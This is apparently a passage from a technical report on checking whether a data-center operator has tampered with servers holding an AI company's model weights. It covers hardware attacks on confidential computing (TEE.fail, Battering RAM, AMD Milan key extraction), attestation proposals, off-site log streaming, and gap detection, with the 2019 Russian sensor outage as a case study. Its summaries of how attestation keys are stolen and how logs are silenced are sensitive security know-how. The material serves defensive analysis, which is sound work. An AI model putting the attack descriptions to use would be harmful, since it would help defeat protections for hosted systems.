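On AMD's Zen 5 processors, the team recovered a signing key that a program was using inside a confidential virtual machine, but not the chip's own attestation key. Sakurai explains that Intel's attestation key, by contrast, is exposed because it sits in main memory. TEE.fail therefore doesn't let an attacker forge AMD's reports, but it can still undermine records that depend on them. If the company's logging program signs its entries with a key inside the virtual machine, the operator could steal that key and write false entries.

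The attack also requires control of the server's operating system, because the attacker has to route the right data past the observing device. The host operator has both that control and physical access to the circuit board, while a burglar lacks the control and a remote hacker lacks the physical access.

The Ritual essay estimates that the attack takes about 15 minutes, while a news report quoted in Schneier (2025), *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, gives three. Either would fit easily into a forty-minute outage, though the attacker would have to build and test the equipment first.

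### WireTap and Battering RAM

WireTap, disclosed a month earlier by mostly the same researchers, also observes memory traffic. It worked on DDR4, an older generation of memory, and extracted an SGX key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. The team used a forged report to join the test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that handles private data, and received the secret seed that its approved machines share. TEE.fail extended the attack to DDR5, the memory in current servers.

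Battering RAM, a device from a separate group that includes researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham, interferes with memory instead of just observing it. It behaves normally while the server runs its startup checks. Later, "with just a flip of a switch", it redirects protected addresses to places the attacker controls, according to its designers' website, quoted in The Hacker News (2025).

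The company can see in its reports the result of a startup memory check that AMD introduced after BadRAM, the same group's earlier attack. Battering RAM starts interfering only after that check has finished, so a report that correctly lists a clean check at 2:50 may be misleading by 2:51.

| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory generation | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Equipment cost | Under $1,000 | Under €50 | Under $1,000 |
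| What the device does | Observes | Redirects memory access | Observes |
| Timing | Key within 45 minutes | Starts interfering after the startup checks | Key in about 15 minutes or less |
| Effect on Intel | Stolen SGX key, forged reports | Reading and writing of SGX-protected memory | Stolen key, forged SGX and TDX reports |
| Effect on AMD | Not a target | Corruption or replay of protected memory | Stolen secrets from inside virtual machines |

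KU Leuven warns that maintenance staff or a government surveillance program could use Battering RAM without leaving a trace. That is probably true of digital records, but while the device is installed, anyone who opens the case and knows what to look for can see it. An unannounced inspection therefore has some chance of finding the device.

Some newer Intel processors have an optional integrity mode that can help against Battering RAM, according to Intel (2025). The mode detects altered memory, so it should do little against TEE.fail, which does not alter memory.

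### Root keys from AMD's Milan processors

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used only software to extract the root secret from AMD's Milan processors, the first generation to support AMD's current confidential virtual machines. With that secret, they could forge AMD attestation reports. The attack assumes full control of the host's software and firmware. The host operator has that control, and a hacker who took over the operator's management network might gain it too.

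The root secret matters because AMD uses it to stop old firmware from posing as new firmware. Each chip derives a separate seed for every firmware version, and the key that signs reports comes from that seed. In simplified form:

seed(*v* − 1) = H(seed(*v*))

The root secret is the seed for the highest possible version, 255. Firmware version 10 receives only seed 10. It can hash that seed to get seeds 9, 8 and so on, but it can't get seed 11 because the hash can't be reversed. An attacker who takes over version 10 therefore can't sign a report that claims version 11.

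An attacker with the root secret can compute every seed and sign a valid report for any firmware version, including ones AMD hasn't released. A Milan report that lists updated firmware is therefore no longer evidence that the firmware is up to date. The attacker can also invent the software measurement in the same report.

AMD replied in April 2026 that it saw no need for action, because the attack depends on an earlier flaw that was already public. The attack does depend on that flaw, but the reply is unconvincing because the attack defeats AMD's remedy for it. AMD could not repair the flaw, which is in code permanently built into the chip, so it raised the firmware's version number to make reports from the vulnerable version identifiable. An attacker with the root secret can put the new number on a report from the old firmware.

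AMD's two most recent processor designs, Zen 4 and Zen 5, are not vulnerable to the first step of this attack. The company that owns the weights should not load them on Milan servers, however well the site is guarded.

A host can sometimes also mislead a verifier with a genuine report. When a confidential virtual machine starts, the host gives it tables that describe the hardware, and these can contain small programs. Shen and Qin cite a 2025 demonstration by Takekoshi and colleagues in which a malicious host used such tables to insert code into the virtual machine. This worked because the startup measurement didn't cover the tables, and the report was correct about everything that was measured. Intel's TDX can measure the tables if the firmware is configured for it, and the company should confirm that the firmware is set up this way before relying on the result.

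### What Intel and AMD promise

Intel and AMD don't treat the physical attacks as failures of their products. Intel says its server memory encryption gives limited confidentiality, and no protection against altered or replayed data, when the attacker has physical capabilities. It says it published this limit in 2021, and it doesn't plan to list the attacks as vulnerabilities. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on the newer attack, which affects its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6. AMD plans no fix either and calls physical attacks out of scope, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

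This position is consistent, and Chuang and colleagues agree that the makers designed these protections for data centers where the operator supplies the physical security. It also covers the risks most customers face. According to the Ritual essay, Google's data centers have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control. A stranger would have to get the equipment past all of that, install it in a working server and come away with the data. This would probably take several people, any of whom could leave traces or talk.

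Schneier objects that physical access is exactly the threat these protections are supposed to meet. Cloud customers could reasonably think so too, since KU Leuven describes the technology's purpose as shielding data "even from the cloud provider itself". The disagreement is about whether "provider" means an individual administrator or the company's management. Memory encryption does protect a tenant from an administrator who has no physical access to the machine. But if management sends a technician to install a device, the facility's guards will let him in.

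*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) treats the data center as a neutral third party, because it would lose far more in reputation and future revenue by attacking its own hardware than it could gain. This argument is persuasive for a large cloud company with many tenants, each holding data of modest value. It is less persuasive for a site with one tenant whose model weights are worth billions, and it doesn't cover an operator acting under government orders.

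### The circle

Intel advises anyone who relies on a report to understand how well the machine is physically protected. For the California company, that advice leads to the following argument:

1. An attestation report is sound if nobody has physically tampered with the machine.
2. The evidence that nobody has tampered with it is the site's badge logs, camera footage and maintenance records.
3. The host operator keeps those records.

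The company wanted attestation because it couldn't fully trust the host's records, but attestation can only be trusted if those records are accurate. Running the badge server in a trusted execution environment wouldn't help, because trust in the badge log would then depend on an attestation report from another machine in the host's building.

A valid report still makes trouble less likely. Suppose the company believes there is a 95 percent chance that a server is sound, a 4 percent chance that someone has altered its software without touching the hardware, and a 1 percent chance that someone has stolen its signing key. On a processor without Milan's flaw, a valid report practically rules out altered software. The chance of trouble falls from 5 percent to about 1 percent (1 in 96), almost all of it from a possible stolen key. Requesting a new report every ten minutes won't reduce it further,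 because someone with the key can produce a valid report every time.

The company can do little about the first premise. Making attestation reliable when a hostile party holds the machine would require different memory encryption, and Intel has told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the encryption in existing processors with an update. Sakurai considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for a robust hardware fix. Several research projects aim to design chips that resist tampering, but according to the Ritual essay, these are years from production.

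The other two premises are easier to replace. The company could get evidence of physical security from something other than the host's records, such as a tamper-evident enclosure that its own inspector checks. Alternatively, it could keep the host's sensors but receive their records before the host has time to change them. The second option is cheaper but weaker, because the host still controls what the sensors detect.

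### Proposals that name the custodian

Most of the repairs proposed since the 2025 attacks establish who holds the machine. This matters because many blockchain networks admit anyone who can present a valid report, so a participant might be running the machine in a garage with a device attached to its memory. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* explains that someone could run Google's published firmware on their own machine and get a report that looks just like one from a Google data center, because Google didn't sign any statement about where the hardware was.

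An attacker can also relay a report by forwarding the verifier's nonce to a clean machine elsewhere and returning that machine's answer. If the report is tied to an encrypted connection, as the company's should be, the secrets go to the clean machine and the attacker gains little from a simple relay. But an attacker can still use a relay to mislead the verifier about where a machine is, or combine evidence from two machines so that it seems to come from one.

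Rezabek and colleagues designed data center execution assurance to prevent such combinations. The confidential virtual machine produces its usual report, and a TPM, physical or virtual, produces a second one signed with a key that the cloud provider has certified. Both reports include some of the same startup measurements, so the verifier can compare them. In the stricter version, for tenants who rent a whole physical server, the virtual machine's report also includes a hash of the TPM's key, so a TPM report from another machine won't match.

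The team built a prototype on Intel servers in Google's cloud and gave a formal proof that the design stops relays, even if the host's software is malicious. But the proof assumes that the provider's site is trustworthy and that the provider carries out no physical attacks, and the California company wants to find out whether both are true.

Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement is simpler. Each Intel platform's certificates contain an identifier, and the owner signs a statement that it controls the platform with that identifier. A factory reset gives the platform a new identifier, which cancels old endorsements and makes a previously stolen key less useful. The Ritual essay reported that Intel hadn't yet released the tools, but by September 2026 Sakurai described the feature as shipping with Intel's attestation software.

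An owner's signature also doesn't show who has physical access to the servers. If an American cloud company owned the servers in Abu Dhabi and a local firm ran the data hall, the endorsement would name the American company, but the local firm's technicians would have access to the circuit boards.

TEE Anchor, Sakurai's proposal, applies the same idea to Intel, AMD and Arm processors. An organization signs a certificate for each chip's identifier, and the verifier checks that the identifier in the attestation evidence matches. The check added about 5 milliseconds in tests on Intel machines, compared with roughly 300 to 550 milliseconds for a TPM report. It works even against a stranger who has extracted a key from their own chip, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to that chip, which isn't on the organization's list.

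Certifying an organization's servers doesn't prevent false attestation by the organization itself. Sakurai excludes attackers who can physically reach the organization's machines and makes the organization responsible for keeping them out. If the organization extracts a key from one of its certified servers, the reports it forges with that key will carry a certified identifier. The certificate is also tied to the chip, not the building, so it remains valid after the organization moves the server elsewhere, until the organization revokes it.

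A report signed with AMD's alternative key for cloud providers likewise identifies the provider, but not the chip. The California company already knows the provider and needs the chip's identity for its inventory.

| Proposal | Who vouches for the machine | A stranger's machine posing as the host's | The host tampering with its own machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center execution assurance | Cloud provider, through a certified TPM | Detected | Not detected |
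| Platform Ownership Endorsement | Owner of the Intel platform | Detected | Not detected |
| TEE Anchor | Any organization that signs chip identifiers | Detected | Not detected |
| AMD's cloud provider key | AMD and the cloud provider | Detected, except perhaps on Milan | Not detected |
| List of approved chips | Whoever draws up the list | Detected | Not detected |
| Proof of Cloud, first level | Human witnesses | Detected | Perhaps, if the witnesses open the case |

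The Ritual essay acknowledges the limit: "Using endorsements means trusting the endorser." Endorsements are a large improvement for a customer choosing between Microsoft's data center and an unknown person's garage, but the California company has already chosen its host and needs to know whether that host opened a server.

### Letting someone else vouch

The last proposal in the table, Proof of Cloud, comes closest to answering that. An alliance of blockchain projects with the same name plans three levels of assurance. At the first level, people check that a particular provider controls particular hardware. The second adds the TPM method of Rezabek and colleagues, and the third adds continuous monitoring. When the Ritual essay appeared, only the first level was in use, and nobody could yet search the alliance's register of approved machines.

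Witnesses can be independent of the host, unlike a certificate the host signs, but they work slowly. If examining one server takes ten minutes, one person needs about 333 hours, or eight working weeks, to examine 2,000 servers. By then, the first server will have gone unexamined for eight weeks. Random sampling would shorten the work but could miss the one server that matters. Witnesses also can't tell that someone extracted a key before the visit if the device has since been removed.

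The company could combine a witness with Sakurai's certificates. TEE Anchor allows any organization to sign, so an inspector who answers to the company could sign for each chip after opening the case and seeing its keys reset, where the processor allows that. The inspector could set the certificate to expire at the next inspection and revoke it after any unexplained outage. The signature would then show that someone other than the host had examined the server on a known date. An operator could still attach a device the following week, remove it before the next visit and blame the outage on a loose cable. The inspector would know to revoke the certificate only if records of the outage and of the door opening just before it reached California before anyone in Abu Dhabi could edit them.

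## Streaming logs off site and detecting gaps

If each device streams its records, sending every entry out of the building immediately, they can reach California before anyone in Abu Dhabi edits them. The stream should never stop, so the California company can notice within minutes when it does. Finding out why it stopped is much harder, because the host operator owns the network that carries it.

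### How a stream works

Suppose the badge controller, each camera and each server at the Abu Dhabi site has its own signing key and counter. When the technician's card opens the hall door at 2:04, the controller gives the log entry the next number, 5118, adds a hash of entry 5117, signs the result and immediately sends it to a server the company runs in California. That server checks the number, hash and signature, then stores the entry.

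A door that nobody uses produces no entries, so the controller also sends a heartbeat every minute. The heartbeat is signed and numbered like any other message, and it reports that nothing has happened. The receiver's acknowledgement contains its latest checkpoint and a fresh nonce. The controller copies the nonce into its next message and keeps each entry until the receiver has acknowledged it. If the receiver gets no valid message for a set time, such as ten minutes, it alerts the company's staff.

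| What the operator does | What the company notices | Which part reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes an entry | 5119 follows 5117 | Numbering |
| Changes the order | Numbers and hashes don't match | Numbering and hashes |
| Replays last night's messages | Old numbers and an old nonce | Numbering and acknowledgements |
| Delays the messages | The nonce takes too long to come back | Acknowledgements |
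| Stops the stream | No heartbeat arrives | Heartbeats and the alarm |
| Gives the sensor a false event | Nothing | None |

Heartbeats also reveal when the end of a log has been cut off, which a hash chain alone can't do. With a heartbeat due every minute, the company knows to within a minute how far the log should extend. The acknowledgements also protect the operator, who can produce the company's signed receipt if the company later claims that the 2:04 entry never arrived.

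### CloudTrail's empty digests

Amazon's CloudTrail already reports quiet periods in this way. AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure* describes a signed digest file that the service delivers every hour. The digest lists the log files delivered in that hour with their hashes and includes the signature of the previous digest, so deleting a digest breaks the chain. After an hour with no activity, the service still delivers a digest, with an empty list.

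A customer can use an empty digest to show that no log files arrived in a given period, according to AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity*. This doesn't show that nothing happened, since the service may not have been logging the relevant kind of event.

Ordinary faults can look like tampering. After a delivery failure, CloudTrail sends the missing digests late and sometimes out of order, so the chain can seem broken until they all arrive.

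A customer can also switch the digests off. In AWS's example, someone disables them at noon on January 2 and enables them again at noon on January 10. No digest covers the log files from those eight days, and the first digest in the new chain doesn't refer to an earlier one. A verifier who tested each chain separately would find both valid. The California company should therefore treat every new chain as a gap the operator has to explain.

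Hourly digests are also too infrequent for a case like the one in Abu Dhabi, because an outage from 2:10 to 2:50 would fall between two of them.

### What the operator can do to the traffic

The operator's network carries every message, so the operator can cut the stream, slow it down or drop chosen parts of it. If the operator could read the messages, it could let the heartbeats through and drop only the entry about the opened server case. The company could tell from the numbering that something was missing, but not what it contained, and the operator could blame a faulty line.

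Encryption prevents the operator from selecting messages by content in this way, but the operator still sees the size and time of each message. A long message sent at 2:10:07, between two short heartbeats, probably contains an event. The devices can hide when events occur by sending messages of equal size at fixed times and including any events in the next message. If 2,000 servers and 500 other devices each send 1,000 bytes every five seconds, the total is 4 megabits per second, about as much as one camera produces. An event may then wait up to five seconds before it is sent.

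Video is too large to stream off site in full, since five hundred cameras at 4 megabits per second need 2 gigabits per second around the clock. The company could stream only the cameras that cover its own racks and have the others send hashes of their footage. The hashes would reveal later changes to the footage, but the operator could still withhold it.

Slowing the stream gives the operator time to decide which messages to drop. An acknowledgement should travel from California to Abu Dhabi and back in well under a second. If the nonces start coming back after eight minutes, something is wrong, but an alarm set for ten minutes of silence would not go off. The company therefore needs a separate, much shorter limit on round-trip time.

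Encryption cannot stop anyone from cutting off the log stream completely, and the stream carries false events, such as the use of a borrowed card, as reliably as true ones.

### What late entries prove

Suppose the line fails at 2:08 and returns at 2:52, and the controller then sends the 44 minutes of entries it has kept. The first entry contains the nonce from 2:07, so the controller made it after 2:07. All the entries existed by 2:52, when they arrived. The company has only the controller's own clock to date each entry between those times.

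How far the company can trust these late entries depends on who could use the signing key. If the key sits in a sealed device that the operator can neither open nor command, late entries are nearly as reliable as prompt ones. Their sequence numbers continue without a break, so nothing the device recorded is missing. The company still can't rule out that someone disturbed the sensor during the outage.

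If the signing key is stored on the operator's badge server, the late entries are no more trustworthy than the maintenance ticket. The operator had 44 minutes to write them and could have given them the correct sequence numbers, hashes and signatures.

Forward-secure logs fall between these cases. *SealFS* (Soriano-Salvador and Guardiola-Múzquiz, 2021) describes one for machines that are often offline. The machine uses up a long file of random key material instead of computing each key from the last, and an auditor keeps a copy of the file on a USB drive. If an intruder took over the controller at 2:20, the company could still trust the late entries written before 2:20 but not those written after. Like other forward-secure logs, this one doesn't protect against an operator that set up the machine.

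Soriano-Salvador and Guardiola-Múzquiz chose local storage partly because they distrust streaming. They note that an attacker can cut the connection to a log server and make the break look like an accident or an unrelated attack. A dishonest operator could do this more easily than anyone, since it also writes the fault report.

### Forty-three minutes a month

Even a reliable connection is down long enough each month to hide tampering. A link that works 99.9 percent of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. By the longer of the two published estimates, someone with the equipment ready could steal a server's attestation key in 15 minutes. The operator could therefore cut the link twice in a month, for long enough to steal a key each time, and still meet a promise of 99.9 percent. A contract should limit the longest single gap as well as the monthly total.

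The company also has to decide how long a silence should last before the alarm goes off. Suppose the 43 minutes consist of 20 interruptions that average 2.16 minutes each, and that their lengths follow an exponential distribution, in which short interruptions are common and long ones rare. The expected number of interruptions longer than *t* minutes is then

20 × e^(−*t*/2.16)

| Alarm after | False alarms per month | Interventions it misses |
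|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 12.6 | Shorter than 1 minute |
| 5 minutes | 2.0 | Shorter than 5 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 0.2 | Shorter than 10 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 0.02 | Shorter than 15 minutes |

If the alarm goes off after a ten-minute gap in the logs, the company gets one false alarm every five months and still catches a 15-minute intervention while it is happening. But the shorter estimate for stealing the key is three minutes, which a ten-minute alarm would miss. A one-minute alarm would catch the theft, but it would also go off for a dozen harmless interruptions a month, and staff would probably stop investigating carefully.

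The receiver can record every gap but sound the alarm only for long ones, so that someone can review the short ones later. Real links also fail for hours when a digger cuts a cable, and the exponential distribution gives such long outages almost no probability. The company should replace these figures with the history of its own link as soon as it has one.

### How suspicious one gap is

Suppose the alarm goes off after 15 minutes of silence. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the operator cut the link to hide something:

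P(cut | gap) = P(gap | cut) × P(cut) / [P(gap | cut) × P(cut) + P(gap | no cut) × P(no cut)]

Assume that the company puts the chance of a deliberate cut in any given month at 1 in 1,000, that a deliberate cut always lasts at least 15 minutes, and that an innocent gap of that length occurs in 2 percent of months, as in the table. Then

P(cut | gap) = (1 × 0.001) / (1 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.999) ≈ 5 percent

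The gap has made a deliberate cut about 50 times more likely than before, and an accident is still the much better explanation.

The result depends heavily on the assumed monthly chance of a deliberate cut. For the same gap, a starting assumption of 1 in 100 would give 34 percent, and 1 in 10,000 would give 0.5 percent. The company and the operator could therefore accept the same data and arithmetic and still disagree about whether the gap justifies an inspection. It is better to settle in the contract what happens after a gap than to argue about probabilities afterward.

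A more reliable link makes each gap more informative. If a second line made innocent gaps ten times rarer, the same 15-minute gap would raise the probability from 0.1 percent to about 33 percent.

An event that coincides with a gap in the logs can be weaker evidence of deliberate intervention than it seems. If 2,000 servers each restart once a month, any 15-minute period has about a 50 percent chance of containing a restart. A restart during the gap therefore at most doubles the odds of deliberate intervention, raising the probability from 5 to about 9 percent. An unscheduled opening of the hall door just before the gap would be stronger evidence. If only 1 in 100 periods at night contained one, and a deliberate intervention always required one, the probability would rise from 5 to about 83 percent. That calculation fails, however, if a technician entered the hall to repair a network switch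 and disconnected the link in the process, because the door opening and the gap would then have the same innocent cause.

Repeated gaps are harder to explain away. If innocent gaps of 15 minutes or more occur at a rate of 0.02 a month, the company should expect about one in four years, and the chance of three or more in one year is about 1 in 500. A careful operator would avoid this pattern by waiting for a real fault and then reporting the repair 15 minutes late.

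### Sensors that fail together

Suppose five sensors are each silent 0.1 percent of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all five are silent at a random moment is 0.001⁵, or one in a thousand trillion. If all five send their data through one network switch that is down 0.1 percent of the time, the chance is one in a thousand. Someone who assumes independence could therefore become certain of sabotage when a single switch has broken.

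At the Abu Dhabi site, the badge controller, cameras and servers probably share a line out of the building, so if all their streams stop at once, that indicates little more than a problem with the line. A partial outage is more informative. If the cameras in one aisle stop while the servers beside them keep sending over the same line, the line works and the fault is closer to the cameras. The company can prepare by asking for a list of what each stream depends on, including its power supply, switches, carrier and the people who can turn it off.

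### Russia's silent stations, August 2019

On August 8, 2019, an explosion at a military test site near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed seven people and briefly raised radiation levels in nearby Severodvinsk. Starting two days later, radiation monitoring stations in Russia stopped transmitting data.

The stations belong to a worldwide network that detects nuclear tests. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna collects the data, but each country operates the stations on its own territory. The radionuclide stations sample the air and measure its radioactive particles, and the mixture can reveal what kind of device released them. In Russia, the Defense Ministry ran both the stations and the missile test that caused the explosion, according to Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast*. The ministry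 was therefore in much the same position as a host operator that keeps the records of its own conduct.

The two stations nearest the site, Dubna and Kirov, stopped transmitting on August 10. The CTBTO contacted their operators immediately, and Russian officials blamed "communication & network issues" (Gordon 2019, *Russian Nuclear Monitoring Stations Went Silent After Missile Blast*). Bilibino and Zalesovo went silent on August 13.

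The CTBTO's head, Lassina Zerbo, published a simulation of where the wind would have carried particles from the explosion. It showed them reaching Dubna and Kirov on August 10 and 11 and Zalesovo on August 13, according to *Radioactive sensors suddenly go offline two days after mysterious nuclear explosion* (Embury-Dennis, 2019). Bilibino, in the far east of Siberia, was outside the map.

News reports gave the number of silent stations as two, four or five, mainly because the information came out in stages. The first reports named only Dubna and Kirov, and on August 19 the CTBTO added Bilibino and Zalesovo. The next day Zerbo announced that Bilibino and a station at Peleduy were working again. Reuters' *Some Russian Radiation Sensors Back Online After Rocket Explosion, Monitor Says* (2019) pointed out that nobody had previously mentioned Peleduy.

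That makes five, the same number that *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?* (Bushuev and Lasica, 2019) gave three days later. It also fits with *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019), which reports that only two of Russia's seven radionuclide stations were sending data by August 13. Meduza identified two stations that kept working, at Ussuriysk and in Kamchatka, both away from the path of the particles. RFE/RL's *Silence At Russian Nuclear-Monitoring Stations Fuel Fears Over Extent Of Deadly Blast* (2019) put Russia's total at six, but the named stations add up to seven.

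Zerbo said that Peleduy and Bilibino were "currently backfilling data" and praised the "excellent cooperation" of the Russian operators. Dubna and Kirov, the stations closest to the explosion, were still not sending data.

On the same day, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said instead that sending the data was entirely voluntary. *Russia says it doesn't have to share data on nuclear blast* (Finnegan, 2019) reports that the CTBTO agreed that sharing the data was "not binding", partly because the treaty had not fully taken effect. Russia could therefore turn off its stations for any reason without breaking a binding rule.

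Many observers thought the timing showed that the silence was deliberate. *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (Pollack, 2019) recounts that Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress, a scientist at the Middlebury Institute in California, calculated that five stations were extraordinarily unlikely to go quiet independently within days of each other. A rough calculation supports this. If each of seven stations independently had a 5 percent chance of failing in a given week, the chance of at least five failing in the same week would be about 1 in 170,000.

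This rules out five separate breakdowns, but the Russian explanation didn't require them. One ministry ran all the stations, and a single fault in a shared network could have cut off data from several at once. Even if such a fault happened only once in ten years, it would be far more likely than five independent failures.

When and where the stations failed is better evidence than how many failed. A shared fault would have had to silence two stations on August 10 and others by August 13, roughly when the particles would have reached three of them, without silencing two stations that the particles would have missed. Bilibino fits this pattern less well.

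Russia also had a motive, because detailed measurements could have helped other governments work out the design of the missile's engine. But Russia's own weather service published a list of radioactive isotopes found in Severodvinsk, which counts against a simple cover-up. Pollack explains that the list confirmed nuclear fission but revealed little else, so it could have satisfied the public without giving away the design.

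In October 2019 Thomas DiNanno, a US State Department official, said the explosion was "the result of a nuclear reaction" during the recovery of a missile from the seabed, according to Bugos (2019), in *U.S. Reveals Assessment of Russian Explosion*. He also said Russia had moved immediately to "shut off the international monitoring stations", Business Insider reported.

That is probably what happened, but the stations' data can't confirm it, because a station sends nothing whether someone has switched it off or its line has broken. The late data would not necessarily help either. Anne Pellegrino, another Middlebury expert, thought the stations had probably kept recording without passing on the results. Even if they had, and each reading carried a valid signature, station staff could have replaced the air sample before the detector measured it.

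Monitoring stations in other countries made it harder to hide an event by withholding data. Jeffrey Lewis of the Middlebury Institute argued that the network was too dense for any one country to do so. The California company has no equivalent unless it can place its own sensors near its servers. The CTBTO kept working with Russia, and its publication *Russia's last global monitoring system station is installed, sending data* reports that all 32 of the country's facilities are now certified.

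### Gaps with innocent causes

Large and competent organizations also lose logs by accident. Late on September 2, 2024, a bug began interrupting the collection of security logs at Microsoft, including records of who had signed in to customers' accounts. Microsoft did not notice until September 5 and took about two more weeks to introduce a partial workaround, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs*. For some services the problem lasted until October 3.

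Digitpatrox's *Microsoft warns it lost some customer’s security logs for a month* quotes Microsoft's explanation that a fix to the log collection service caused the program that uploads logs to freeze. The program kept collecting entries and saving them on the local machine but stopped sending them. When the local storage filled up, new entries overwrote the oldest ones. Once restarted, the program sent the remaining entries.

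The failure suggests two rules for the Abu Dhabi stream. Heartbeats have to pass through the same program and the same queue as the log entries. Most of Microsoft's program was working normally, so a heartbeat from a working part of it would have shown no problem. The local storage also has to be large enough to hold the logs from the longest likely outage, with room to spare. One server can produce about a gigabyte of audit logs a day, so a month's worth needs only about 30 gigabytes.

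Microsoft's customers could not always fill the gap with other records. One of the affected services recorded the use of digital signatures, and when its logs were incomplete, Microsoft billed customers too little. A cloud bill, like the one in the US labor board dispute, is therefore independent evidence only if the provider doesn't calculate it from the same logs.

A second failure at Microsoft lasted much longer because the stream never stopped completely. From February 17 to November 17, 2025, a coding error kept some sign-in events from reaching one of its security products. Office 365 for IT Pros' *New Microsoft Defender Revelation Reopens Troubling Quality Questions* (2026) reports that Microsoft told customers about the error in March 2026, more than three months after fixing it. The events remained available in another Microsoft system throughout. An alarm for a stopped stream would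 not have detected the error. Numbering each entry at its source would have exposed the first missing event as soon as the next one arrived.

In the Gulf, the innocent causes of gaps in logs now include war. Iranian drones directly struck two Amazon data centers in the UAE in March 2026, and another strike damaged one in Bahrain. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) describes structural damage, power failures and water damage from fighting the fires. In April the disruption spread to a second group of data centers in Bahrain and took Amazon's whole Bahrain region offline. In September, Amazon announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones.

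Write-once storage protects a log from deletion, but a log stored only at one of those sites would still have been lost. A copy streamed to California would have survived up to the last message before the strike.

The strikes also change the Bayes calculation. Innocent gaps become much more common during a war, so each one is weaker evidence of a deliberate cut. But a government at war may also have more reason to order the operator to let it into a data center, and it could blame the resulting gap on a real attack. The company can't count on these two effects to cancel out. It would be safer assuming it knows nothing about the servers at a damaged site until someone has inspected them.

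### What to do about silence

Most outages are accidental, and a second carrier prevents many of them. If two lines each work 99.9 percent of the time and fail independently, both are down for 0.0001 percent of the time, or less than three seconds a month. But two carriers may share a trench, a power supply or a room in the operator's building. The company should ask for a map of both routes and compare the failure histories of the two lines.

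A satellite link needs no trench. It couldn't carry footage from 500 cameras, but it could easily carry short heartbeat messages. If 2,500 devices each send a 200-byte heartbeat every minute, they need about 67 kilobits per second. The company would then know during a cable failure that the devices were still running. If the heartbeats also included hashes of recent log entries, the operator could not rewrite those entries undetected before the cable came back.

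Backup links make a deliberate outage harder for the operator to explain away, though they don't prevent one, since its staff can unplug two cables and a satellite terminal as easily as one cable. A single cable fails by itself every few weeks, but if all three links fail in the same minute, the operator has to name a common cause that the company can check.

| Remedy | Against accidents | Against an operator that wants silence | Main cost |
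|---|---|---|---|
| Second carrier | Prevents most gaps if the routes are separate | Makes a cut harder to explain | A second line |
| Satellite link | Keeps heartbeats going when cables fail | Makes a cut harder to explain | A terminal, and the host's permission |
| Agreed consequences | Doesn't prevent gaps | Makes each gap expensive | Inspections after innocent gaps |
| Halting work | Doesn't prevent gaps | Limits what the operator can do during a gap | Lost computing time |

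In the Russian case, nothing followed automatically from the silence, and agreed consequences would have made a difference. The California company could write a scale of consequences into its contract. After a gap of more than ten minutes, the operator would have a day to supply the stored entries and an explanation. After a gap of more than an hour, or a third gap in one quarter, an inspector chosen by the company would examine the machines, and the company would load no new models until the inspection was complete. These steps would apply whatever the cause, so nobody would need to prove that the operator had cut the line.

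An operator could fairly object to being fined for a gap caused by a cable cut or drone strike that it had no part in. An inspection is easier to defend because it restores the information lost in the gap, and an honest operator benefits from the result. The company could offer to pay for inspections that find nothing.

Halting work is the most forceful remedy because it takes effect before anyone has judged the cause. The company could release the key to the weights for only ten minutes at a time, and each acknowledgement from California would extend that by another ten minutes. If the acknowledgements stopped, software inside the server's protected environment would erase the key and the weights from memory and shut down.

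The choice of alarm threshold matters even more if each alarm halts the cluster. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, a cluster of 16,000 GPUs costs $48,000 an hour. If each halt lasts two hours, a ten-minute threshold with 0.2 false alarms a month costs about $19,000 a month, while a one-minute threshold with 12.6 false alarms costs about $1.2 million. Halting on alarms also lets anyone who can cut a cable near the site stop the company's service.

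A halt doesn't protect the company completely. The operator can freeze a virtual machine before the ten minutes are up, so the software never erases anything and the weights stay in encrypted memory while someone works on the circuit board. Shutting down the server also can't recover weights or a signing key that the operator has already stolen. The company would at least know when the server froze, and it could refuse to send the key again until its own inspector had opened the server's case.

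## Instruments the host does not control

An inspector who opens the server case after an outage sees only what is still there. An instrument that was recording at 2:10 would give the California company better evidence, provided the host operator could not control the readings. Even if the company owns the instrument, it can't rely on the readings if the operator can open the housing or use the signing key.

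### Four tests of independence

An instrument's independence depends on who built it, who holds its keys, who can reach it and who carries its data. A builder can hide a function in it, and a key holder can sign false readings. Someone who can reach it can tamper with it or change what it senses. Whoever carries the data can delay or withhold it.

| Equipment | Who built it | Who holds the keys | Who can reach the inside | Who carries the data |
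|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host's own camera or badge reader | Host's supplier | Host | Host | Host |
| AI chip that signs attestation reports | Chip vendor | The chip, certified by the vendor | Host | Host |
| Jointly used instrument | Either side's supplier | Verifier | Host only with the verifier present | Usually the host |
| Verifier's own instrument | Verifier's supplier | Verifier | Verifier, under escort | Host, or a separate link |

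The last column matters least, because a carrier can withhold signed and numbered messages but can't alter them undetected. *The Impact of Safeguards Authentication Measures on the Facility Operator* (Tolk, Merkle and Aparo, 2008) mentions a nuclear installation whose signed data travels over the host country's network and is stored on the host's computers. The host's physical access to the instrument matters much more. The AI chip does well on who built it and who holds its keys, yet a host with access to the circuit board can steal the signing key.

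### Joint use at nuclear plants

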